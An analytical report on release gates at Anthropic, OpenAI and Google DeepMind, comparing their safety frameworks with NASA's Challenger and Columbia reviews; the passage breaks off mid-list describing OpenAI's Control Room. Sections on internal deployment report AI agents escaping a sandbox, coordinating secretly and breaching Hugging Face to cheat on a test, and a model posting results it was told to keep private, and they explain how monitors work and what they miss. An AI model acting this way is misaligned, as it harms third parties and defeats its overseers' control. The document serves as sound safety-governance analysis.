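# Release gates at frontier AI developers: which features Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have and lack

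## What a release gate is and which features to check for

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each of these three has published a policy on how it assesses the severe risks of a new model, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and on the safeguards it will have in place before release. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, filters, access limits, monitoring and security. Decades earlier, spaceflight and aviation also faced the question of whether such a policy can stop a launch, and their engineers answered it with gates.

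A release gate is a decision point that a product must pass before it ships, where the default is not to ship. Somebody sets blocking criteria beforehand, which are written conditions that stop the launch if the product fails them, and somebody holds a veto, the power to stop a launch that others want. An advisory review can look almost the same from outside, because the same experts meet, read the same test results and write a report. But if an advisory report is negative, the people who want to launch can still go ahead without breaking any rule. At a gate, they need either a waiver, which is a recorded, signed permission to launch with a named criterion unmet, or an override, in which a higher authority decides to launch despite the reviewer's objection.

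NASA's launch commit criteria for the Space Shuttle included both kinds of condition. On the night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, the weather where ships were to recover the spent boosters was outside the written limit. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that this limit was "an advisory call", meaning that it required managers only to discuss the weather. Mulloy complied by telephoning the Shuttle programme manager to discuss it, and the programme manager decided to proceed.

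### Eight features

A process needs the following features if it is to work as a gate.

- A defined scope. Any product or use that the rules leave out will ship unchecked.
- Blocking criteria written before the results. People who already know the result can set the bar just below it.
- A default of no launch. Missing data or an unfinished test then delays the product instead of letting it through.
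- A named person with a veto. If stopping the launch is everybody's job, each participant can assume that someone else would have objected.
- An override path that leaves a signed waiver. Every set of criteria eventually meets a case its writers did not foresee, and a signature ties the exception to someone who has to answer for it.
- Reviewers independent of the launch team. A person whose budget or next contract depends on the date has a reason to read doubtful data kindly.
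- A record of the decision. Without one, nobody can later establish which criteria the product met and who waived the rest.
- A fresh check after changes. An approval covers the product that the reviewers examined, under the conditions they assumed.

A process can have all eight features and still pass a bad product, for instance because nobody thought of the criterion that mattered. That is partly what happened with the Challenger launch, where several features also existed on paper but failed together.

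### The Challenger launch

NASA's flight readiness review had four levels. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts of the vehicle were ready. NASA's project managers at Level III and the programme manager at Level II then added their endorsements, and the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. A mission management team took charge 48 hours before launch and held a structured meeting a day before launch to close open items and hear about new problems. This procedure is close to an ideal release gate, and the Rogers Commission found that NASA had followed it for Challenger.

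The fault lay in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters. Since December 1982 NASA had classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no back-up and their failure could destroy the vehicle. After a 1985 flight came back with an eroded secondary seal, the booster project placed a launch constraint on later flights. Mulloy, whose project had imposed the constraint, also waived it for six flights in a row. Neither the Level I and Level II managers nor the launch director knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger. The project had also stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was left out of the log that would have reported it to higher management. According to the Commission, managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk.

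On January 27, 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch fell to about 26 degrees Fahrenheit. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, feared that the rubber O-rings would seal too slowly in the cold. In a teleconference that evening, their vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, which at that point gave Thiokol an effective veto, regardless of its formal authority.

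Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Thiokol engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision among themselves and rejoined the call to recommend launch. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The Commission still concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position at the urging of Mulloy and Hardy's NASA centre, against the views of Thiokol's engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". A veto gives little protection if its holder depends on the party that wants to launch.

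The testimony also shows that the default changed from no launch to launch in one evening. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work. They could not, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of the seals on Challenger did not. But Thiokol's data were also too weak to show that the seals would hold in the cold, which should have been enough reason to wait under a default of no launch.

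The launch commit criteria set no limit on joint temperature, and Mulloy objected to Thiokol's writing one on the eve of launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing criteria. His objection rested on a sound principle, that the criteria should come before the results. But he treated the absence of a limit as permission to launch, although conditions were outside anything the reviewers had considered at the formal review on January 15. On the morning of the launch, an ice crew measured about 8 degrees Fahrenheit near the bottom of the right-hand booster and did not report it, because no launch criterion covered surface temperature.

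Since no written criterion applied, Mulloy saw no need for a waiver and considered the dispute settled at his level. When he called the programme manager about the recovery weather, he didn't mention the argument with Thiokol that had just ended. The launch director later testified that he would have expected the 53-degree limit to be among the launch criteria and would not have launched if he had known about it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

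### After Columbia, and a gate outside the company

NASA lost a second orbiter, Columbia, on February 1, 2003, after foam from the external tank had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA's programme management rules now provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety and health who report separately from the programme's managers. The rules also include a formal dissent process, in which the two sides write down the agreed facts and their positions and can take the dispute as far as the NASA Administrator.

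After the change, NASA's Administrator could still overrule the safety staff. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against flying Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of the tank's foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why, and Discovery flew safely in July. A gate allows for this kind of override, in which everyone in the chain knows of the objection and one identifiable person answers for the decision.

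In civil aviation, a regulator outside the company makes the final decision. An American manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the design, and each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate before it may fly. If existing standards do not fit a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it, and major changes to an approved design need a new approval. But the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. During development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control function more power. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the change.

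### The three frameworks

The AI industry's nearest equivalent is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with such a policy when version 2.2 of Anthropic's, dated May 2025, was current. All three frameworks below were voluntary at first, though some jurisdictions have since attached legal duties to such policies.

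Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest of the three companies' policies. Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a list of later versions and their changes. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite, and three more versions followed by the end of May. The latest version known in December 2026 is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. It covers recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, periodic Risk Reports on Anthropic's models, and governance. Because five versions took effect in under five months, anyone judging a 2026 launch first has to establish which version applied that day. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* calls the RSP a voluntary framework and quotes Anthropic's early hope that such policies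 would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The version that is probably still in force dates from April 15, 2025. It tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and sets two capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. News reports are an unreliable guide to the framework's text. Help Net Security still listed persuasion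 among its risk areas in August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI had moved it elsewhere. OpenAI announced that month that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No published successor is known as of December, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on November 18, describes newer practices, including a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next.

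Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and it undertakes to detect when a model reaches one and to prepare mitigation plans for that event. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* as of July 2026 was 3.1. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on April 17, describes the framework as a set of protocols for severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but found its new governance section thin and saw continued reliance on the company's internal judgment.

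### Promised, shown, not public

An organization can commit to a release gate in writing without having one that works, as the Shuttle's review papers show. Outsiders also see only part of what an AI developer does, so this report uses three verdicts to separate the kinds of evidence.

"Promised in the policy" means that the company's own text, in the version that applied at the time, commits it to the feature. For example, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before the company deploys a "High" model. A feature missing from the text counts as not promised, and readers can check the omission themselves.

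"Shown in practice" means that the public record contains at least one case of the company doing the thing. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and on February 10, 2026, it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. The record can also include lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy allowed. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it often proves less than it seems to. OpenAI states that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that OpenAI can stop a launch, but OpenAI did not say in that statement who stopped this one or which criterion the model had failed.

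"Not public" means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has the feature. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal use of a model, but the published version is redacted, and outsiders cannot check what the missing passages contain. A feature with this verdict may still exist, since an officer may have used a veto in a closed meeting. A feature can also have two verdicts, for example when a company promises a review in its policy but does not publish the outcome.

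## The steps from evaluation to launch decision at each developer

Before a launch, all three developers need to know how much harm the model could help cause without safeguards, and how much of that danger remains with safeguards in place. OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess this for a specific model before a specific release. Anthropic's fullest assessment is in a report published every few months, regardless of what it is launching, and its policy has much less detail on individual launches.

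### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the longest written sequence of steps for a single launch. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices fit new laws. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI starts with "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of abilities that approximate the dangerous one. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some test whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work, and others whether it can use software tools, for example to order precursor materials online. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold.

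OpenAI wants the results to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model, so testers use the model's most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks). OpenAI still treats any one-time result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after the test.

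OpenAI then compiles the scores, and anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company. If the SAG finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, it recommends safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve laboratory studies, an assessment by outside evaluators, or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model.

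The scores inform the SAG's finding but do not settle it, because the SAG also weighs other evidence, such as doubts about a test's method. This is reasonable because the tests only approximate the danger. The outcomes listed in the framework also favour caution. It describes a finding of "not crossed" only for a model that scores below the indicative thresholds, and for a model that scores higher it lists a finding of "crossed" or a deep dive. But OpenAI says only that the SAG's decision "can include" these steps, so the SAG could probably clear a high-scoring model without breaking a rule.

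The finding can come in stages, as it did with OpenAI's Astra, a model then awaiting release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. It then gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and announced on September 1 in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

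If a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. To do so, it lists the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and picks safeguards against each. It then decides how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. OpenAI treats malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own, against its developers' intentions. For malicious users, OpenAI might argue that the model keeps refusing even when people try to trick it, that monitoring would catch them before they did much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, it might argue that the model can't carry out a harmful plan alone, or that human and automated overseers would stop it.

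The finished Safeguards Report sets out the routes to harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. OpenAI starts work on the safeguards before the SAG's formal finding if the model looks likely to cross a threshold. It also expects most deployments to reuse safeguards from earlier ones and need little new stress-testing. The report for a routine launch may therefore rely largely on tests that OpenAI ran for an earlier launch.

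The SAG considers both reports, the description of the threat, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it is confident in the safeguards, it recommends deployment. If it isn't, it can ask for further tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a different form of deployment, such as a more limited release. OpenAI asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while mitigating the risk.

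The recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership makes the final go/no-go decision and can do so without the SAG's participation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board can review the decision.

By November 2026 OpenAI was describing a somewhat different arrangement, with safety reviews as a model moves from research to employee use and then to outside users. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the framework sends every covered deployment to that group. Perhaps the SAG now reviews only some launches, or OpenAI may mean that smaller decisions between the stages do not all need the group's attention. A statement that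 the SAG reviewed a particular recent launch is therefore better evidence than the 2025 framework.

### Anthropic

OpenAI notes in its framework that its two reports parallel a pair at Anthropic. Anthropic introduced that pair, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report, in version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024. That version also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds, which Anthropic found increasingly hard to make. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling out a crossing required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later and made the Risk Report the main document.

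Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own subject experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. For each covered model, they describe its capabilities, its behaviour in tests and the safeguards around it. They then estimate the remaining risk from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

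Next, Anthropic asks its staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders too. The August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment.

The draft and the comments then go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member who implements the policy. The two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the final decision on "any downstream deployment or development plans". They then promptly share the report, the internal comments and their decisions with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a trust separate from Anthropic's management that has powers over the board. The board and the LTBT have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

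This review does not take place before each launch, though it would be a fairly complete launch review if it did. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and states explicitly that it will not publish one with each new model. The report covers the models publicly available on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so most of what it assesses is already in use. If Anthropic launches a model the day after the coverage date, the first Risk Report to cover it could come about seven months later, because up to 30 days pass before the current report appears and up to six months more before the next. If Anthropic withdraws the model before the next coverage date, no Risk Report has to cover it.

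The policy requires much less for an individual launch. Anthropic has to determine whether the new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The comparison covers chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. If it is, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys the model, covering matters such as how the model's capabilities and tendencies change the earlier conclusions.

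Anthropic does not define "significantly", and nobody outside the company can check a decision that a model fell short of it. A strength of the comparison is that it uses the models Anthropic has publicly analysed, not simply its previous release. Several small improvements that Anthropic does not analyse will therefore eventually add up to a significant one.

The steps that produce a Risk Report do not clearly apply to this separate analysis, because Anthropic describes the drafting, internal comments and joint approval only for Risk Reports. One of the RSO's duties does apply to a single launch. The RSO must approve "relevant" deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. But Anthropic does not specify which deployments are relevant, or what document the RSO must have when a launch falls between two Risk Reports.

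The last Risk Report also partly constrains later launches. Anthropic commits to keep its practice consistent with the safeguards the report describes, or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A launch with weaker safeguards than the last report described would therefore not automatically violate the policy.

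Anthropic's policy does not commit it to giving a reviewer a full report before each launch, but the company probably does more before a launch than the policy requires. The policy mentions in passing that each new release comes with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and its framework covers Google's models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a "critical capability assessment" before a new frontier model's first external deployment. The assessment centres on early-warning evaluations, which use specific threat scenarios to test how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level (CCL). As at OpenAI, testers try to give the model suitable scaffolds and computing power. For the CCLs on AI research, Google DeepMind may also use evidence of how much AI has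 sped up its own work, since it does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into using the model for AI research than it does itself.

Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), to the scheme that Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had announced the previous September. A TCL marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight.

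Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL to catch a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company examines how close the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk with internal and, if necessary, external experts, and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist mainly of safeguards. If the model still seems far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may instead be to update the alert threshold.

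An alert does not stop a launch, because Google DeepMind considers the risk of deploying a model acceptable if the model has reached no TCL or CCL. So for many models the process ends with the capability assessment, and the finding that a model is below every level matters more than any later step. Google DeepMind does not say who makes that finding. At OpenAI, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report for every covered model, including those below the thresholds.

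If the model has reached a TCL or CCL, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and tests how well they work. It then prepares a residual risk assessment, an evaluation of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The company can take into account how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models and, for misuse risks, what other public models can already do. If the model has reached a CCL, the company must also write a safety case, which it defines as an "assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

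The framework then requires approval for external deployment, which takes place "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". For the levels that concern AI research and misalignment, the same rule extends to high-risk uses inside Google. This is close to a default of no launch, and it is more direct than OpenAI's wording, under which the SAG only makes recommendations. But Google DeepMind does not identify the governance function. In a short section on governance, it mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, and says that it has clearly allocated the responsibilities, but does not list them. Outsiders can therefore tell that somebody had to approve the residual risk, but not whether that was a committee, a safety officer or the executive in charge of the product.

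### Which releases the rules cover

New flagship models usually go through these steps at all three developers. OpenAI applies them to every frontier model it plans to release externally. Google DeepMind requires an assessment of every new frontier model before its first external deployment, with an exception for small trials. Anthropic requires a separate analysis if it determines that a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, as a new flagship usually will be.

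Developers release many updates, and a full review of each would be slow. OpenAI's rule covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. One of OpenAI's examples is an update with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. But OpenAI promises the scalable evaluations only for covered models, so someone has to notice the unexpected gain by other means before the rule applies.

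Google DeepMind's written policy is to run a quicker "material capability change assessment" after a round of post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. This assessment considers the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may include some automated early-warning tests. The new version needs another full assessment only if it has materially greater capabilities and Google DeepMind believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company counts two versions as the same model if they come mainly from the same foundational training run, regardless of their product names. A release with a new name may therefore get only the quicker check.

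Distilled models are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. OpenAI covers them if they show unexpectedly large gains. If the larger model was below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for the smaller one. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a separate rule for distilled models. Google DeepMind may run its quicker check on models that are not at the frontier. Anthropic includes a distilled model in its next Risk Report if the model is publicly available on the coverage date.

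A model can also become more dangerous without any change to its abilities. If a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. OpenAI's framework explicitly covers such changes, for example releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or adding significant new features, if they mean that an existing report no longer reasonably applies. Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's provides most clearly for a fresh check after changes.

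Google DeepMind requires a new capability assessment only if capabilities have increased. If a model has already reached a TCL or CCL, publishing its weights would seem to count as another external deployment and so need the governance function's approval. If it has not, the framework treats the model as acceptable for deployment in general. Anthropic's requirement for a separate analysis also depends only on capability, so making the same model available in a riskier form does not trigger one. Its RSO does review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, and Anthropic later reports noteworthy changes to safeguards.

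Small trials before a general release may leave another gap. Google DeepMind may skip the critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. This exception seems sensible because the company assumes the worst about the model and relies on the limited access. But Google DeepMind does not explicitly say that a later, wider release needs the skipped assessment, although this is the natural reading.

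Someone also has to decide whether the rules cover a doubtful case. At OpenAI, the SAG makes the final determination, so the group that reviews models also decides whether a model needs its review. At Anthropic, the RSO makes judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy. Google DeepMind doesn't say who decides, and writes only that "we determine" whether a new version needs another assessment.

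None of the three developers requires a minimum time between giving reviewers the evidence and launching. NASA held its top-level review about two weeks before a Shuttle flight, but a frontier developer could give its reviewers the final report the day before a release and follow its own written steps. OpenAI has a fast track for the SAG, but it is for a risk of severe harm that develops suddenly, not for an approaching launch date.

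The table lists the steps as the three companies have written them down.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts the process | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and has no Safeguards Report for the risk | The calendar, every three to six months; at a single launch, a "significantly more capable" model | The first external deployment of a new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater capabilities |
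| Capability tests | Scalable evaluations, then a deep dive if the SAG asks for one | Capability and alignment evaluations | Early-warning evaluations |
| Document on capabilities | Capabilities Report | Risk Report; at a single launch, a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | No named report; a response plan after an alert |
| Document on safeguards | Safeguards Report | The same Risk Report | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case at a CCL |
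| Review | SAG, which makes a recommendation | Internal comments on the Risk Report, usually with some from outside | An unnamed governance function, if the model has reached a TCL or CCL |
| Decision | The CEO or the CEO's designee | CEO and RSO for the Risk Report and plans that follow from it; RSO for "relevant" deployments | The same governance function for the residual risk; nobody named for models below every level |
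| After the decision | The SSC can review it | The board and the LTBT receive the Risk Report and the decisions | Material updates to a safety case go back to the governance function |
| Doubtful cases of scope | SAG | RSO | Nobody named |

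## What is reviewed before release, during training and internal use

Most of the steps described so far lead to a decision about public release. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often used it inside the company, and the model can do harm at each of those stages. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* lists several ways this could happen. An employee could use an unrestricted version for a cyberattack or hand the model's weights to a foreign government. A misaligned model could copy itself to a server the company doesn't control. It could also quietly falsify the experiments of researchers who rely on it, which matters more as models write more of their successors' code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared internal testing to a test flight in which the plane crashes onto people who weren't on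 board.

Testing a model before release adds to the danger, because OpenAI has to run it in something close to its most dangerous form to learn what an attacker could get out of it. A gate at public launch does not make that test safe.

### The Hugging Face incident

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Transformer described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR, which investigated the incident, reported on August 26 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some of the agents ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails, and others ran on a more capable, unreleased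 OpenAI model.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

Neither safeguard rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* seems to have applied to these models. The rule for the High level covers deployment, and OpenAI was only testing them. The rule for the Critical level covers development, but OpenAI first put a model at that level on September 1. That model, Astra, was not involved in the incident, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. As far as the published text shows, OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to run the test.

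The July test was probably also outside OpenAI's monitoring. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored high-risk internal uses and its frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an expansion beyond those two areas after the incident. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them). That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, but the result suggests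 that monitoring would have left plenty of time to intervene.

In an earlier case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, an unreleased model in ordinary internal use ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use, improved the safeguards and then restored access. No law required this, as Transformer pointed out, but OpenAI also appears to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the withdrawal and the report's candour but objects to treating such episodes as faults to patch one at a time, arguing that a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions will also get better at it.

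### Two pauses at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and it assessed each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18) gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level. By then, the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28 while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the models' behaviour.

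Some of Astra's training and testing met the new security standards and went ahead. Help Net Security reported that much of the rest stayed paused until OpenAI had moved it to better-protected systems. The standards were therefore a blocking criterion for those workloads.

The second pause began after September 20, when a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. Training resumed on October 1 with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

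The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop training even when the delay is expensive, but weaker evidence that it has a gate. The August pause had some basis in the framework's rule for Critical models. But OpenAI does not seem to have published, before either incident, the conditions that would require training to stop or allow it to restart, and it decided when to stop and restart after something had gone wrong.

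### The monitoring rule of August 2026

OpenAI's monitoring system first uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

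The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools after August 7, when it concluded that the model might be Critical. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

This is an operating practice, because it governs work that has already started and nobody has to pass it to begin. If the evidence is unclear after half an hour, the work stops, and the people who want to continue have to show that the alert was false. That requirement was one of the features missing on the night before the Challenger launch. The rule's weakness is that it does nothing about behaviour the classifiers miss. In its November account, OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring depends on how much a model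 reveals in its reasoning and actions. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat.

### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier check, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, a type of document that comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested using them for decisions about internal deployment.

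Under the guidelines, several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case. Each of them should be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

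The guidelines also recommend blocking thresholds tied to how often a model recognises that it is being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which gives no value for any threshold. They also recommend operating practices, such as storing records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later. The newspaper notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

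If OpenAI made all of this binding, a training run would need prior approval from people who could each refuse it, which is more than the company's framework requires for a public launch. But in September these were guidelines that OpenAI expected to revise, and *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* does not specify which of them the company already had to follow.

OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* suggests that decisions during a training run still depend heavily on judgement. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, but the post gives no level at which a run must stop. There is reason to be cautious about setting one, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a score that justified confidence in one model may mean less for the next. Without a set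 level, though, people who want to finish a run can more easily argue that a warning sign is tolerable.

### The 35-second control

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job requests an identification number from Control Room.
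2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
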